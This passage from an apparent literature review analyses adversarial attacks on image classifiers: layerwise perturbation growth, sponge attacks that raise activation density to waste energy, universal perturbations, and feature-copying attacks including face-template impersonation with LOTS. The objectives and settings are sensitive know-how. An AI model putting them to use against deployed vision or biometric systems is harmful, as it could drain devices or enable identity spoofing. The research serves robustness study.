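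The number of values per stage also affects the shares. On CIFAR-10, the largest $A_k$ usually occurred at the last step, where the network converts its final internal representation into one score per class. In ResNet-18, this step goes from 512 values to 10. If it left the Euclidean norm of the difference unchanged, dividing by the number of values would by itself give $A_k = 51$. The same calculation gives 5.1 for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and 0.5 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. On those two datasets, the largest $A_k$ in both ResNets moved to the step from the third stage to the fourth, so where the peak occurs may partly reflect the number of classes.

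A single transition can also span many layers. The fourth stage of ResNet-34 contains six convolutions, and if each amplified the difference by a factor of 1.3, the squared difference would grow 23-fold. Steady growth cannot fully explain the jumps, though, because the third stage has 12 convolutions and should then have produced the largest one. On ImageNet, the VGG networks had their largest jump in the first stage.

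Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, built a tool that draws an image's path through a network as a line. The lines often show a "turning point" where the adversarial image leaves the original's path. They fit the idea of sudden jumps but are weak evidence for it, because the tool reduces each layer's output to a single number and cannot preserve most distances. Yun and colleagues call their assumption an empirical hypothesis that depends on the setting.

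### Superposition and the number of active features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the sensitive directions arise from superposition. In this account, a layer represents each feature of an image, such as a colour or a texture, as a direction in its activation space. A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer stores more than $n$ features by using directions that overlap slightly, which it can do if most features are absent from most images.

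Features interfere with each other when their directions overlap. If features $i$ and $j$ have unit directions $f_i$ and $f_j$, activating feature $i$ with strength $a_i$ also produces an apparent activation of $a_i\,(f_i \cdot f_j)$ in feature $j$. On ordinary images few features are active, and a negative bias can remove the small false signals. An attacker can change many features at once so that their false signals add up. Suppose 64 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the target has a bias of −0.1. Raising one of the 64 by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the target's input, which the bias removes, but raising all 64 by that amount adds 0.32, which is enough to activate the target. The falsely activated features can then interfere with others in the next layer, so the error can accumulate with depth.

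The causal evidence comes from toy models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. When Gorton and Lewis made the features sparser, superposition increased and the models became more vulnerable. Training the models on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the models stored features in opposite pairs. A ReLU can separate such a pair because only one of the two directions gives a positive value.

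Nobody knows the true features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few features from a long learned list. Gorton and Lewis counted the active features in ResNet-18 for 100,000 images of each type.

| Part of ResNet-18 | Clean count | FGSM count | Ratio to clean | PGD count | Ratio to clean |
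|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 1.28 | 40.4 | 1.12 |
| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 1.29 | 42.1 | 1.28 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 1.10 | 75.9 | 1.23 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 1.03 | 101.5 | 1.39 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 1.02 | 351.4 | 2.79 |

"Layer 1" to "layer 4" are the network's four stages. FGSM's effect on the count fades with depth, much as Müller and Quiring say an input's influence on density does, but PGD more than doubles the count in the last stage. FGSM computes the gradient only once, and that gradient becomes a poor guide to deep layers as units switch on and off along the way, while PGD recomputes it after every small step.

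These counts differ from ReLU density because a feature is a combination of channels, so the number of active features can change while every unit stays active. Suppose a layer has two units and the autoencoder's features include the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations (2, 2) can be represented with the third feature alone, while (3, 1) requires the first and third. Density is 100% in both cases, but the number of active features rises from one to two.

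The rise in layer 4 could also be explained without superposition. An autoencoder learns its features from ordinary activations and may need many more of them to describe unfamiliar ones. Counts for random noise or for clean images that the network misclassifies would help to separate the two explanations, but Gorton and Lewis report only clean, FGSM and PGD images. There is also some doubt about the set-up, because they list 256 to 2,048 channels for the four stages. Those are the figures for ResNet-50, while the stages of the standard ResNet-18 have 64 to 512.

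The PGD result limits the claim that an input loses control with depth. If the attacker optimises an input over many steps, it can have its largest effect in the last stage, even on a measure of sparsity. But the attacks targeted the label, and the extra features were a side effect. The attacks therefore influenced the feature count without showing control over it, which would mean moving it to a chosen value. The result also doesn't test Müller and Quiring's statement about density.

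### Layers where the difference shrinks

Some measurements show no steady growth. Yoon and colleagues followed perturbations through five networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. The Euclidean difference between clean and perturbed activations, divided by the number of values in the layer, stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and then rose sharply in the final fully connected layer. The cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two activation vectors, increased gradually in ResNet V2-50, VGG-19 and SENet-154, but went up, down and up again in Inception-ResNet V2 and DenseNet-201. In the last layer, it fell almost to zero in every network except ResNet V2-50.

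Normalisation causes part of the sharp rise in Euclidean difference. If every value changes by the same amount, the norm of the change grows only with the square root of the number of values, so dividing by the full number makes the change look smaller in larger feature maps. The same change per value gives a result 22 times as large in an output of 200 values as in a feature map of 100,000. Cosine distance avoids this problem, and it still shrinks partway through two of the networks.

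Many of the images in these averages also did not fool the networks. Yoon and colleagues generated the perturbations on a ResNet-18 surrogate, and at the weakest setting ResNet V2-50 still classified 98.9% of the images correctly. A white-box attack on each network might have produced steadier growth.

Khalooei and colleagues found the largest relative differences near the input. On CIFAR-10, the peak was at the first or second convolution in VGG-19 (the paper gives both answers in different places) and at the second in WideResNet, a variant of ResNet with more channels. If the peak is that early, later layers must reduce the relative difference. One likely cause of the early peak is that the first layer responds weakly to flat patches, which removes much of the original signal but can let a finer-grained perturbation through. Ding and colleagues saw a difference of only 0.01 after the first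 activation function of VGG-16, but their attack used the smallest perturbation that worked, whereas Khalooei and colleagues ran PGD with a fixed budget of 8/255.

Average pooling can shrink a perturbation too. If a final feature map has 49 positions and the perturbation changes each by the same amount with random signs, averaging reduces the change about sevenfold and leaves a signal shared by all positions intact. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows theoretically that larger feature maps before average pooling help a network resist perturbations, and that this does not hold for max pooling. Making the maps larger, by enlarging the input or changing the strides, improved both ordinary accuracy and robustness in networks such as VGG and ResNet-18. However, if an attacker gives the changes the same sign at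 every position, averaging does not reduce them.

Training can also reduce the growth. Khalooei and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples and added a penalty on the relative difference in the most vulnerable layers. In their MNIST network, the difference in the penalised layer became very small. Against a large FGSM perturbation of 0.4 on MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy to 95%, from 72% with adversarial training alone. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation of 0.03, accuracy was 44% with normal training, 72.2% with adversarial training and 73.4% with the penalty added, so most of the gain came from adversarial training. FGSM is a weak test of either method.

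Gorton and Lewis examined ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained with different perturbation budgets. The larger the budget, the more accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations with a fixed number of features. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine texture, which leaves less detail in the activations to reconstruct. Either change would give an attacker fewer sensitive directions to use.

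## Why is making activations large different from making many of them non-zero?

A perturbation can change activations throughout a layer while leaving the density, or share of non-zero units, almost unchanged, so an attacker has to decide what to maximise. In a layer of four units, the activations (10, 0, 0, 0) have a Euclidean norm of 10 and a density of 25%, while (2, 2, 2, 2) have a norm of 4 and a density of 100%. An attacker who maximises either the norm or the sum of the activations (10 against 8) prefers the first result, while one who maximises the number of non-zero units prefers the second.

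### What each objective rewards

A gradient-based search follows slopes, so the useful comparison is how much each unit adds to the objective when its activation rises slightly. For the norm, this slope is

$$\frac{\partial \|a\|_2}{\partial a_i} = \frac{a_i}{\|a\|_2}$$

A unit therefore earns reward in proportion to how active it already is. The mean activation treats all active units alike.

A count of active units has no useful slope, so Krithivasan and colleagues replaced it with a steep curve, $\tanh(\beta a)$, which is 0 for an inactive unit and close to 1 for a clearly active one. Its slope is $\beta\,(1-\tanh^2(\beta a))$.

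Sponge poisoning, the training-time attack mentioned earlier, needs a smooth count too. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes its target as an estimate of the $\ell_0$ pseudo-norm, the number of non-zero elements. A standard estimate of this kind gives each activation the score

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2+\sigma}, \qquad \text{with slope} \quad \frac{2\sigma a}{(a^2+\sigma)^2}$$

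where $\sigma$ is a small positive constant.

The table shows the slope of each of the four objectives with respect to each unit's pre-activation. The layer's pre-activations are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and −0.01, with $\beta = 20$ and $\sigma = 0.0001$.

| Pre-activation | Mean | Norm | Tanh count | Smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.995 | practically 0 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.100 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
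| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 19 | 50 |
| −0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The norm's gradient is largest for the unit at 1, which is far from switching off. The gradients of both counts are largest for the unit at 0.01, which a slight change to the image could switch off, and close to zero for the unit at 1.

The constant $\beta$ sets how far the attack rewards the size of activations or their density. For small $\beta$, $\tanh(\beta a)$ is close to $\beta a$, so the objective is roughly proportional to the sum of the activations. For large $\beta$, it approaches a count of the non-zero activations. When Krithivasan and colleagues varied $\beta$ on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack reduced sparsity more as $\beta$ grew, until the gain levelled off. This is fairly direct evidence that rewarding the count raises density more than rewarding size does, though the test isn't perfectly clean, because a larger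 $\beta$ also gives density more weight relative to the objective's other term, which preserves the label.

They also tried a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-\beta a})$, and found that tanh reduced the final sparsity by a further 8% on average at the same $\beta$. The two curves are more similar than this suggests, because the sigmoid equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\tanh(\beta a/2)$. Using the same $\beta$ for both therefore compares a steeper tanh with a gentler one that has half the weight.

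### Inactive units pass no gradient

The bottom row of the table is zero in every column because a small change to an inactive unit leaves its activation at zero. This is a problem for an attacker who wants more non-zero activations, since the inactive units are the ones that have to change.

The published attacks mostly do not address this problem. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri and Garg, 2017) and *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu, 2018) both compute their objectives from activations after the ReLU. Krithivasan and colleagues use the values that enter each layer, which in most places are ReLU outputs. None of the three papers discusses the missing gradient.

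Their searches can still switch units on by accident, because units share pixels. Suppose every weight in a 3×3 kernel is 1/9, one unit is active, and its neighbour one pixel to the side has a pre-activation of −0.01. Brightening every pixel in the active unit's patch by 0.03 raises that unit by 0.03. Six of the nine pixels are also in the neighbour's patch, so the neighbour rises by 0.02 and switches on. This overlap can also work against the attacker, since a unit with the opposite kernel would fall by as much.

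Whether a unit that has just reached 0.01 stays on depends on the objective. Under the tanh count its slope is 19, so the search will tend to keep it on. Under the norm its slope is only 0.01, so the search will readily turn it off if that enlarges a unit that is already large. Momentum may also help. Krithivasan and colleagues carry 90% of the previous direction into each step, which can move the image across a region where some units supply no gradient.

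Applying the sigmoid to the pre-activation instead of the activation would give inactive units a non-zero slope. With $\beta = 20$, the slope would be 2.1 for a unit at −0.1, but about 0.000002 for a unit at −0.8, like the one on the bright-to-dark edge in the earlier example, which is too small to help in practice. With $\beta = 2$, the slope at −0.8 would be 0.28, so an attacker could start with a small $\beta$ and increase it as more units approach their thresholds.

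### Attacks that make activations large

Mopuri and Garg wanted a single perturbation that changes the labels of most images, and they wanted to build it without any training images. With no images there are no labels to change. They fed the perturbation $\delta$ to the network by itself and searched for one that produced high activations in every convolutional layer:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \bar{a}_i(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty < 10$$

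Here $\bar{a}_i$ is the mean activation of layer $i$ after the ReLU, $K$ is the number of layers, and the limit is measured in brightness levels out of 255. They expected the spurious activations in each layer to distort those in the next, until the useful signal from the real image no longer determined the label.

They chose a product over a sum because it gave stronger perturbations. With a sum, the search can succeed without raising a layer whose activations are small and hard to increase. With a product, doubling a mean of 0.01 has the same effect as doubling a mean of 100, and a single layer with a mean near zero sharply lowers the whole product.

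The search quickly drives pixels to the limit of ±10, and clipping then cancels most further steps. Mopuri and Garg therefore shrank the perturbation to ±5 every 300 steps, which kept its pattern and gave the search room to continue.

The resulting perturbations changed the predicted label for 82% of the ImageNet validation images on VGG-F, 81% on CaffeNet, 56% on GoogLeNet, 47% on VGG-16 and 44% on VGG-19. VGG-F and CaffeNet are the two shallowest networks. The searches that Mopuri and Garg timed took between one and about two minutes. An earlier method that starts from 10,000 training images took between one and almost four hours on the same networks.

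In their method GD-UAP, Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu replaced each layer's mean with its Euclidean norm. The norm favours units that are already large, so the new objective puts more emphasis on size. They compared the two objectives using the same improved search, with real images added to the perturbation. Perturbations found with the norm changed more labels on all three networks: 91.5% against 88.4% on CaffeNet, 77.8% against 72.7% on VGG-16, and 66.7% against 65.4% on ResNet-152. The differences are modest, but they agree with the results Khrulkov and Oseledets got by varying $q$, where emphasising large changes also altered more labels.

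GD-UAP also has two versions in which the attacker adds the perturbation to another input instead of feeding it to the network alone. One uses Gaussian noise with the same mean and range as real images, and the other uses training images. The table gives the percentage of labels changed on each network, alongside the percentage for random noise of the same maximum size.

| Network | Random noise | Perturbation alone | Added to Gaussian noise | Added to training images |
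|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 12.9 | 84.9 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| VGG-F | 12.6 | 86.0 | 91.8 | 92.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 10.3 | 58.6 | 71.4 | 83.5 |
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 45.5 | 63.1 | 77.8 |
| VGG-19 | 8.4 | 40.7 | 64.7 | 75.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.0 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 66.7 |

The extra input matters because the perturbation has to act on a network that is already responding to a photograph, whose values span a much wider range. Mopuri and colleagues checked whether the network's response to the perturbation alone predicts how the perturbation changes its response to a photograph. In VGG-16 the two were not equal, so the network doesn't just add its response to the perturbation to its response to the photograph. But they were strongly correlated, which is enough to guide a search for perturbations.

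The relative difference between the original and perturbed activations of VGG-16 grew at every successive layer they plotted. At the input to the final classification layer it averaged 0.87 for the perturbation built alone, 1.14 with Gaussian noise and 3.17 with training images. The last of these figures says something definite about size. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a relative difference of 3.17 is possible only if the perturbed activations have at least three times the norm of the original ones. (For random noise the paper gives a difference of just 0.0006, which is hard to reconcile with the 8.6% of labels that this noise changed.)

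Both papers describe their attacks as making neurons "over-fire" or "misfire", which suggests that more units are active, but neither reports how many are. A threefold increase in the norm could come from three times as many active units with somewhat larger activations, or from the same units at three times their usual activation. The objective does not favor activating more units.

Mopuri and colleagues found the same distinction in the output of a network that estimates the distance to every pixel of a street scene. Without an attack, 83% of its estimates fell within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The perturbation built with Gaussian noise reduced this share to 46%, while the one built with training images reduced it only to 71%. But the average squared relative error rose from 1.1 to 3.3 with the Gaussian-noise version and to 10.3 with the training-image version. Which attack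 looks stronger depends on the measure, because the Gaussian-noise version caused moderate errors in many pixels, while the training-image version caused large errors in fewer.

### Using size to get density

Shumailov and colleagues wanted density, and one of their two attacks on image classifiers pursued it through size. Müller and Quiring call it Sponge-L-BFGS, after the optimisation method that performs the search. It minimises

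$$-\sum_{l} \|a^l\|_2$$

which adds up the norms of all the activation maps $a^l$ in the network.

Because this objective is a sum of layer norms, large layers dominate it. If activations have a similar typical size everywhere, a layer's norm grows with the square root of its number of units. The first layer of ResNet-18 has 802,816 units and a layer in its last stage has 25,088, so raising every activation by 1% adds 5.7 times as much to the objective in the first layer as in the last stage. *Fast Feature Fool* uses a product instead, so both increases would count equally.

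Sponge-L-BFGS does raise density. On ResNet-18, it starts from random-noise images with an average density of 0.495 and reaches 0.672. Its images produce small convolution outputs in the early layers, which is surprising for a search for large norms. Perhaps small early outputs lead to larger activations later in the network, or perhaps many small activations add up to a larger norm than a few big ones. Müller and Quiring don't report the norms, which would help to separate these explanations.

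Cinà and colleagues tried the same kind of objective in sponge poisoning and rejected it. When training rewarded the Euclidean norm of the activations, the poisoned networks mostly used slightly less energy than clean ones on a simulated chip that skips zeros. When it rewarded a smooth count of non-zero activations instead, the poisoned networks used 1.12 to 1.57 times as much energy as clean ones, depending on the dataset and network. This comparison is the clearest evidence that large activations don't reliably mean many non-zero ones. But it may exaggerate the problem for attacks on inputs. An attacker who influences the weights can enlarge a few activations almost without limit, while one who changes only the image is limited by the fixed weights and the pixel range.

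The other attack by Shumailov and colleagues, Sponge-GA, counts zeros directly. It is a genetic algorithm that starts with a pool of random images. In each round, it runs the images through the network, scores each one by its number of zero activations, selects images by score, combines them and adds noise. It needs no gradient, so inactive units don't cause difficulty. An attacker who can't see the activations can use measured energy or response time as the score instead. The algorithm is slower than a gradient-based attack because it gets only one number from each image it tries, while a gradient gives a direction for every pixel.

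### Counting with a gradient

Krithivasan and colleagues combined a count with a gradient. Their attack minimises

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{l} W_l \sum_{n} \tanh\big(\beta\, a_{l,n}(x)\big) + c\,L_{\mathrm{ce}}(x)$$

where $k$ is the total number of units and $a_{l,n}$ is the $n$th value entering layer $l$. The weight $W_l$ is the share of running time or energy that layer $l$ takes on the target hardware, so the search spends its effort on layers where zeros save the most. $L_{\mathrm{ce}}$ is the classification loss, measured against the label that the network gave the original image, and $c$ sets its importance. The attack preserves that label even when it was wrong, because the aim is to leave no trace in the output.

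Each search takes 75 to 100 steps of a fixed Euclidean length. After every step, the attacker clips the pixels to the valid range of 0 to 1. If there is a perturbation budget, the attacker also keeps the image within a Euclidean distance of 0.8 or 0.9 of the original. An outer loop can adjust $c$ by binary search, but a single pass at $c = 0.5$ worked nearly as well.

Averaged over the four networks, the reductions in sparsity given earlier are by a factor of 1.25 under this budget and 1.70 without it. A reduction by a factor of 1.7 takes a network from 60% sparsity to 35%, so its density rises from 40% to 65%. Krithivasan and colleagues give 2 to 3 as the upper limit, but that limit applies to the increase in *density* when sparsity starts at 50–70%. The factor for sparsity would be infinite if an attack removed every zero.

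On MNIST, part of the gain may come from the input pixels themselves rather than from any effect on the network. About 80% of the pixels in these images are zero, and the objective includes the values that enter the first layer. An attacker with no limit on how much they can change the image can raise the non-zero count by making the black background very slightly grey. Images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain almost no zero pixels, so this doesn't apply to the other three networks.

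The label constraint barely weakens the attack's effect on sparsity. On the MNIST network, the attack with $c = 0$ reduced sparsity by a factor of 1.85 and accuracy by 70%. At $c = 0.3$, the factor was still 1.83 and accuracy didn't fall at all. A search can raise the count of non-zero activations in many ways without moving a layer along the few sensitive directions that decide the label. The tanh count helps because making an active unit larger doesn't increase it.

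Results on unfamiliar networks support the same conclusion. Krithivasan and colleagues used one CIFAR-10 network to build images that make activations denser while preserving the label, then ran them on three other networks. The reduction in sparsity was only 10–12% smaller than that of a white-box attack on those networks, but accuracy fell by nearly 60%.

They then added a second stage for networks they could not inspect. It restores the label with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's confidence scores. Restoring the label changed sparsity by at most 2%. The two-stage attack reduced sparsity by a factor of 1.43 to 1.67, but took 78 minutes per image on VGG-16, compared with 20 minutes for the white-box version. The white-box attack took less than half a minute on the three smaller networks.

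### Seven networks compared

Müller and Quiring compared the two sponge searches with two simpler methods of their own on seven networks. One uses the near-uniform noise described earlier. The other runs the ImageNet validation images through the network and keeps the 100 that produce the densest activations. The table gives the average density over 100 images for each attack and, in brackets, the minutes per image for the two searches.

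| Network | All photographs | Densest photographs | Near-uniform noise | Sponge-L-BFGS | Sponge-GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.592 | 0.680 | 0.710 | 0.672 (28) | 0.668 (25) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.517 | 0.575 | 0.600 | 0.571 (27) | 0.593 (51) |
| ResNet-101 | 0.506 | 0.555 | 0.580 | 0.551 (62) | 0.584 (71) |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.578 | 0.576 (67) | 0.581 (83) |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.397 | 0.437 | 0.462 | 0.464 (103) | 0.467 (106) |
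| DenseNet-201 | 0.478 | 0.513 | 0.530 | 0.556 (136) | 0.551 (100) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.621 | 0.669 | 0.684 | 0.651 (23) | 0.672 (50) |

Near-uniform noise gives the highest density on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. On ResNet-101 and the DenseNets, one of the searches does better, by 2.6 percentage points on DenseNet-201 and by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on the others. Generating the noise takes practically no time, not counting a small search for its best mean brightness. Choosing the densest photographs takes at most 0.13 minutes for each one kept, since a single pass over the validation set supplies all 100.

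The genetic algorithm, which counts zeros, beats the norm-based search on five of the seven networks, by up to 3.3 points, and loses on the other two by about half a point. This fits the idea that counting is the better objective, especially as the norm-based search has the advantage of gradients, but the ranking may not be reliable. Müller and Quiring's versions of the two searches differed from the densities published by Shumailov and colleagues by an average of 3.8 points for the genetic algorithm and 2.3 points for the norm-based search, in opposite directions. Implementation details therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice of method.

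None of these methods makes nearly all activations non-zero. The best result on each network corresponds to a 1.13- to 1.41-fold reduction in sparsity, well below the 1.55- to 1.82-fold reduction that Krithivasan and colleagues report without a budget. The difference may be due to their objective, which combines a count with a gradient, or to their networks, for which they list no batch normalisation layers. No network appears in both papers, and neither paper tests the other's attack.

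An obvious experiment would be to start a count-based search from near-uniform noise. Müller and Quiring start both searches from random noise across the full pixel range, which produces sparser activations than photographs on most of the networks, so each search has to reach flat surfaces before it can improve on them. On DenseNet-201 the searches improved on near-uniform noise, and a better starting point might lead to similar gains on other networks.

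Müller and Quiring also ran the images they had chosen for each network on the other six and found that the images raised density there too. This is unsurprising for near-uniform noise, because only its mean brightness varies with the network. It is still the most useful result in the comparison for an attacker who can't query the target at all, because one set of images works on many networks and takes almost no effort to make.

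### Does higher density cost more energy?

Müller and Quiring measured density, not energy. How density affects energy use depends on whether the hardware skips zeros, and Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU code generally doesn't.

Krithivasan and colleagues used simulators to estimate the extra running time and energy. On Cnvlutin, an accelerator designed to skip zeros, their attack without a budget increased running time by a factor of 1.48 on average and the product of energy and running time by 1.79, which implies about 21% more energy per image. On SparCE, a general-purpose processor with extensions for skipping zeros, running time rose by only 4–14%, because such processors spend much of their time on loop counters and memory addresses, which zeros don't reduce. The least sparse adversarial image on each network was 1.58 to 1.78 times less sparse than the least sparse ordinary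 one, so a system with just enough capacity for every ordinary image in the test set could still fall behind.

Others have measured smaller increases. Gu and colleagues cite a failed reproduction in which energy use rose by at most about 3%. That result comes from the same study that introduced SkipSponge, an attack that raised energy use by up to 13.1%. If both attacks were measured in the same way, insensitivity to sparsity in the measurements can't alone explain the 3% figure.

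A clear rise in density can have only a small effect on energy use. Near-uniform noise raises the density of ResNet-18 from 0.592 to 0.710. If every layer's density rose in proportion, a chip that skips all zeros would perform 20% more multiplications. If multiplications used 15% of the chip's energy, with the rest going to memory, control and idle power, total energy would rise by 3%. The 15% is invented, but every device has some fixed overhead.

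Average density also doesn't show where the new non-zero values are. In the first stage of ResNet-18, an activation typically takes part in 576 multiplications in the next convolution (nine positions for each of 64 kernels). In the last stage, which has 512 kernels, it takes part in up to 4,608. An extra active unit late in the network can therefore require eight times as many multiplications as one near the input. Attacks that work mostly in the early layers, as Müller and Quiring say theirs does, raise density where each extra unit adds the fewest multiplications. Krithivasan and colleagues use layer weights to account for this difference.

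The best-known figure for sponge examples, an increase in energy and latency of about 30 times, comes from language models, not image classifiers. According to Gu and colleagues, most of that increase was due to longer text sequences and little to lost sparsity.

Spiking neural networks are a case where the cost does follow activity closely. Their units send brief all-or-nothing signals, called spikes, over a series of time steps. On hardware built for them, a unit that doesn't spike causes almost no work. Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, attacked three such networks, for digits, spoken sounds and hand gestures. They measured cost in synaptic operations, which count each spike once for every connection it travels along:

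$$\text{SynOps} = \sum_{\text{units}} \text{outgoing connections} \times \text{number of spikes}$$

With a perturbation designed for each input, the number of operations rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and the networks kept their original answer for at least 98% of inputs. A single fixed pattern for all inputs raised the number by a factor of 1.09 to 1.24, and Gu and colleagues report that it preserved only 73–91% of the answers. The energy figures are again estimates. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, a published figure for the energy per operation on Intel's Loihi chip. This calculation leaves out the power that the chip uses regardless of spikes.

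Raptis and Stratigopoulos contrast this with conventional networks, where the number of multiplications barely depends on the input unless the hardware skips zeros. They also mention an earlier group that tried to slow the forward pass of the object detector YOLO with one universal perturbation, failed, and attacked its post-processing instead. In a spiking network, the difference between (10, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) can't arise within a time step, because every output is 0 or 1, so the squared norm equals the number of active units.

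## How do attacks give activations a chosen pattern, distribution or range?

An attack on energy use needs many active units, but it matters little which ones. More specific attacks copy the activations that another image would produce, reverse the balance between strong and weak units, or change the label while keeping every unit close to its usual behaviour. Attacks on encrypted networks only have to push one value out of its range. The difficulty of an attack depends largely on how many values must be right at once.

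### Copying another image's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, start with a source image $I_s$, which the result must resemble, and a guide image $I_g$, whose activations it must copy. If $\phi_k(I)$ is the list of activations that image $I$ produces in layer $k$, they solve

$$\min_I\ \|\phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta$$

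The objective contains no label, and it penalises activations that are too large as much as those that are too small. Suppose the source gives the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) and the guide gives (0, 0, 0, 4), so the squared distance between them is 32. An image with activations (2, 0, 0, 2) reduces the squared distance to the guide to 8. An image with activations (0, 0, 0, 40) increases it to 1,296 because it activates the right unit far too strongly.

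Most of their experiments used a limit $\delta$ of 10 brightness levels out of 255 and CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They often targeted FC7, the last layer before the class scores. For 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the altered image never kept the source's label, and in 95% of cases it received the guide's label. The guide was not visible in the altered images.

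The activations also matched more closely than the label requires. In 71% of pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in FC7 among the training images of the guide's class. Sabour and colleagues then built a Gaussian model of the activations of natural images close to the guide, and the altered images fitted it well. Images from an ordinary attack on the label did not fit a model built the same way around their own nearest neighbour.

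An image can copy the guide much more closely at some layers than at others. The table gives the remaining distance to the guide as a fraction of the original distance between source and guide, averaged over pairs. Conv2 is the output of the second convolution, and Norm2 is that output after pooling and normalisation.

| Largest change per pixel | Conv2 (186,624 values) | Norm2 (43,264 values) | FC7 (4,096 values) |
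|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A ratio below 0.5 guarantees that the altered image is closer to the guide than to the source. The ratio falls below 0.5 at FC7 with a change of 5 levels per pixel, but the second layer needs a change of more than 20. The attacker's influence grows with depth for this goal, while Müller and Quiring report the opposite for activation distributions.

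Depth probably explains more of this difference than the number of values to control, since a small perturbation has only two layers in which to grow by Norm2 and seven by FC7. The number of values may also matter, because the image has 154,587 pixel values, about 38 for each unit in FC7 but fewer than one for each value in Conv2. It cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Norm2 has less than a quarter as many values as Conv2 and the search gets no closer there.

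The effect also appears in untrained networks. When Sabour and colleagues gave CaffeNet random weights, the ratio in FC7 at 10 levels was again 0.12 if the weights were orthogonal and 0.26 if they were ordinary random weights. The earlier calculation for wide random networks may partly explain this. In that calculation, unrelated images move closer together with depth, while small perturbations keep their relative size. By the seventh layer, the distance between two unrelated images has roughly halved, so a perturbation of the same size covers about twice as large a fraction of that distance.

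The search also depends on units switching on and off as the image changes. Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, found the best perturbation for that approximation, and tried it on the real network. The perturbation never reduced the distance in FC7 below 80% of its original value.

### A new pattern at the same density

In the same experiments, Sabour and colleagues compared pattern and density directly. For several layers of CaffeNet, they measured how much the share of active units changed from the source to the altered image. They also measured overlap, the number of units active for both images divided by the number active for at least one.

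| Layer | Change in density, copying attack | Overlap with source, copying attack | Overlap with source, label attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0 points | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolution | 2 points | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolution | 0 points | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 7 points | 12% | 39% |

In the fifth convolutional layer, the overlap was 33% and the density did not change, so about half of the source's active units switched off and an equal number of others switched on. An attacker can thus replace much of a deep layer's pattern without changing its density. The attack was not trying to change density, so this result does not show that density is hard to control. The guide is also an ordinary photograph, so copying its activations would normally give an ordinary density.

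The method did not always work on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters, and in those cases Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to raise the perturbation budget until traces of the guide image became visible. It also often failed in FC7 of a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, although targeting the same network's class scores worked. They suggest that fine-tuning may have made distance in FC7 a poor measure of similarity.

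### Matching a face template

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced this search with a cheaper one that only follows gradients. LOTS stands for layerwise origin-target synthesis. Each step moves the image $x$ against the gradient

$$\eta = \nabla_x\, \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - f^{(l)}(x)\|^2$$

where $f^{(l)}(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ and $t$ is any list of target values. The target does not have to come from a single image. LOTS scales each step so that the most affected pixel changes by one brightness level, and stops when the match is good enough. It has no perturbation budget, but Rozsa and colleagues counted an attempt as a failure after 500 steps, because longer searches gave clearly visible changes.

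LOTS was tested on VGG Face, a network trained to recognise 2,622 people. Many face recognition systems discard the final layer of such a network and compare an earlier layer's values, called a descriptor, with a stored template for each person. In this test, each template was the average descriptor of up to 50 photographs. The descriptors were taken from FC7 before the ReLU, so units with negative values still had a gradient. This avoids one of the problems of the sponge attacks.

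Starting from photographs of 12 people, Rozsa and colleagues tried to imitate every person in the dataset, making about 31,000 attempts with each type of attack. Every attempt succeeded against systems that compare descriptors, and about 98% succeeded against the complete network, whether LOTS targeted its final output or the descriptor. The perturbations used against the descriptor systems were also generally less visible, as measured by a score designed to approximate human perception.

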